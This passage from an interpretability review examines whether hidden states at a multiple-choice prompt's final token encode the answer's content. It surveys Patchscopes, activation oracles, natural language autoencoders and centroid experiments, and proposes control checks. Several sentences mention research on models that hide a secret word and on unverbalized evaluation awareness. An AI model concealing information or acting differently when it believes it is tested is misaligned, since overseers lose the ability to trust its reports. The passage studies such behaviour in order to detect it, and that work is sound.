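In training, both terms always favour the same class. In the third row, the position favours "B" and the symbol favours "C". If a is slightly larger than b, the probe will predict "B" nearly every time, even though the state also encodes the symbol. The same problem applies to the relabelling test by Wong and colleagues, where the same kind of probe followed place at the end of the list and symbol near the output. Testing whether a state encodes both requires two new probes trained on lists with random letters, one to predict the place and the other the symbol.

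### Turning a hidden state into text

A third group of methods has a language model describe the hidden state. In *Patchscopes* (2024), the experimenter copies a state from the prompt under study to a placeholder in another prompt and lets the model continue. The second prompt can be a series of words, each repeated after an arrow, so that the model tends to repeat whatever word the copied state represents. This method needs no training and gave better results than vocabulary projection in the paper's tests. Given the final token's state from the banana prompt, the model might continue with "yellow" or "B". If the state holds both, the continuation may show only the stronger one.

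*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also notes that continuations from early layers are noisy and can match the expected word by accident, so it repeats each patch three times and reports filtered results as well. Gong and colleagues point to evidence that familiar word associations can override the copied state. For example, a model that picks up "banana" from the state might well continue with "yellow" simply because the two words are associated.

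*LatentQA* trains a model for the job. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several language models to answer questions about the hidden states of the original. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder for each hidden state and a question in plain English. After an early layer, the method adds the state v to the placeholder's own state h, scaled to the same length:

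new state = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a model received, some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, and others require the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the given states. One test used models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

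Suppose a researcher gives the oracle the state at the colon after "Answer" and asks which colour the model has chosen. If the oracle replies "yellow", it may have read the model's choice from the state. It may also have recovered the word from the list, because it has learned to recover earlier text. Or it may have answered the question itself, since it is a copy of the model and can use the same stored information about bananas.

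Questions that the model gets wrong help show what an oracle has read from the hidden state. If the model outputs A, for "grey", when the right answer is "yellow", an oracle that replies "grey" has probably read something about the model's choice. A reply of "yellow" would be ambiguous, because the state may hold a right answer that never reached the output. Some attention heads seem to hold such answers.

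Asking the oracle to choose among the four colours creates a new multiple-choice question with its own biases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks its oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and puts the two words in both orders to cancel a preference for the later one. Doing the same for four colours would take at least four orders.

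Open questions avoid that bias but often get vague replies. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that in a test of oracles for Qwen3 on safety tasks, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle might reply "The model is selecting a colour", which would be true but would not identify the colour. Failure to name the colour would not show that it is missing from the state, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) stresses that a state can contain a concept that the oracle cannot put into words.

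*Natural language autoencoders*, developed in 2026, describe a hidden state without being asked a question, so the wording of a question can't suggest an answer such as a colour. One model writes a description of the state, and a second model tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains such a pair on single-token states from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B.

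A good reconstruction supports the description as a whole, but not every statement in it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses descriptions that say a model believes it is being tested. A state that encodes only that the prompt looks artificial would change in the same way when experimenters switch between test and real use. The description "the model prefers answer B" has the same weakness when options are labelled A to D in order. B is then always the second option, so a state that encodes only "second" would produce this description in the same cases as a state that encodes "B".

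### The answer's text at the final token

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether the answer string can be decoded at the final token of a prompt that asks for a letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues and *The Hard Decision Layer* tracked the labels. The probes by Park and colleagues and by Wong and colleagues predict option numbers. The main tests of activation oracles concern other things, such as secrets and the effects of fine-tuning.

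The nearest experiment uses questions without options. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters about 2,256 facts from Wikidata, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" Only 62 different answers occur (countries, cities, languages and sports), so many questions share each one. For every layer, Rana computed a *centroid* for each answer:

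c(a) = average final-token state of all training questions that the model answered with a

Rana checked whether the hidden state for a new question, about a different person, town, film or company, lay nearest the centroid of the answer the model went on to give. In Llama 3.1 8B, it did for 32% of questions at layer 14, 71% at layer 15 and 94% at the best layer. With shuffled answers, the match rate was 6 to 8% across the models, and with a vector built only from the question's spelling, it was 11 to 18%. The other models showed similar jumps at 62 to 71% of their depth.

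Rana then tested what the centroids near the end of Llama's layers encode. Centroids built from plain questions worked equally well on reworded ones (94%). Centroids built from one kind of question, such as a person's citizenship, identified the same country in questions about towns and films (91%). Removing the output directions of all the answers' names made no difference (94%), so a centroid encodes more than a raised logit for a name such as "Argentina".

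Moving a state between centroids changed the answer. For questions the model had got wrong, Rana used

new state = h + c(right answer) − c(given answer)

Moving the hidden state this way at 90% of the network's depth produced the right answer in 83 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 2 to 4% for random moves of the same length. Moves made before the jump almost never worked. Rana acknowledges that moves so close to the output may write the answer into the state directly, so the failure of the early moves is better evidence that the models use the centroids.

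Rana also acknowledges that a centroid might represent either the answer or a plan to output it, and that the tests can't distinguish the two. A prompt with lettered options could distinguish them. If the model is about to output B and its hidden state is near the centroid for "Argentina", that would be hard to explain as preparation for the next word.

Rana also asked each plain question in multiple-choice form, with the four options in four orders, but used the results only to sort the models' errors. A wrong answer to the plain question counts as a *near miss* if the model picks the right option in at least three of the four orders. Near misses made up 60% of the wrong answers in Llama 3.1 8B and 6% in Llama 3.2 1B. Guessing independently in each order would produce a near miss about 5% of the time, so the smaller model's near misses may be mostly luck. In near misses, the right answer's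 centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state at the layer of the jump.

The missing experiment would apply the centroids from the open questions at the final token of the lettered versions. It would have to test for the option the model picks there, since the near misses show that this often differs from the open answer. If the state were closer to the chosen option's centroid than to the other three, with letters and order varied, it would contain information about the answer's content. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a list of options and a request for a letter may shift the whole state, and the centroids might then miss an answer that is present.

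### Checks for a claim to have read content

A readout that returns "yellow" at the final token could have found the colour in several uninteresting ways. Each of these checks removes one of them:

| Check | Change to the banana prompt or the readout | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | use D, C, B, A or Q, Z, R, X as labels | the readout follows the symbol |
| Reorder | put "yellow" in each of the four places | the readout follows the list position |
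| Paraphrase | replace "yellow" with "the colour of a lemon" | the readout recognises a particular word |
| Hold out strings | train the readout without any question that has "yellow" among its options | the readout has learned which strings are often right |
| Remove the options | ask the question alone | the readout copies a word from the list |
| Intervene | replace "yellow" with "blue" in the state | the model holds the information but does not use it |

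Relabelling and reordering belong together, because relabelling alone leaves "yellow" second, and a readout of position still leads to the right colour.

Holding out strings matters because exams reuse answers. In Mantha's training data, 64.5% of the questions share their right answer with at least one other question. Picking the option that was most often right in training, without reading the question, is right 28.1% of the time. A probe with one class for each string can't return a string that wasn't in its training data. Testing on held-out strings therefore requires a readout that compares the hidden state with a vector for any text, as Mantha's networks and Gong and colleagues' method do.

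Another useful test, alongside asking the question alone, is to offer a list of options that lacks the right answer. If the right answer is yellow and the options are grey, purple, blue and pink, the model must still choose one. A readout that keeps returning "yellow" identifies the content of the right answer but not the model's choice. A readout that returns "purple" when the model picks "purple" is closer to what someone checking the model's answer wants.

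To intervene, the experimenter would push the final token's state from "yellow" towards "blue" at a layer before the letter appears. If later layers use the colour to find the label, the output should change to whichever label "blue" has. The patching design discussed with MIB, which gives a different output for each possibility, can test the same thing without a trained readout.

Random pushes of the same length are a necessary control, and they are more likely to produce the target answer by chance here than in Rana's experiment. There, random pushes changed the reply in 14 to 34% of cases but rarely produced one particular answer out of dozens. With four options, a changed answer can only be one of three other letters. If random pushes change the letter in 30% of cases, they will select "blue" in about 10% of cases by chance, and the targeted push has to do clearly better than that.
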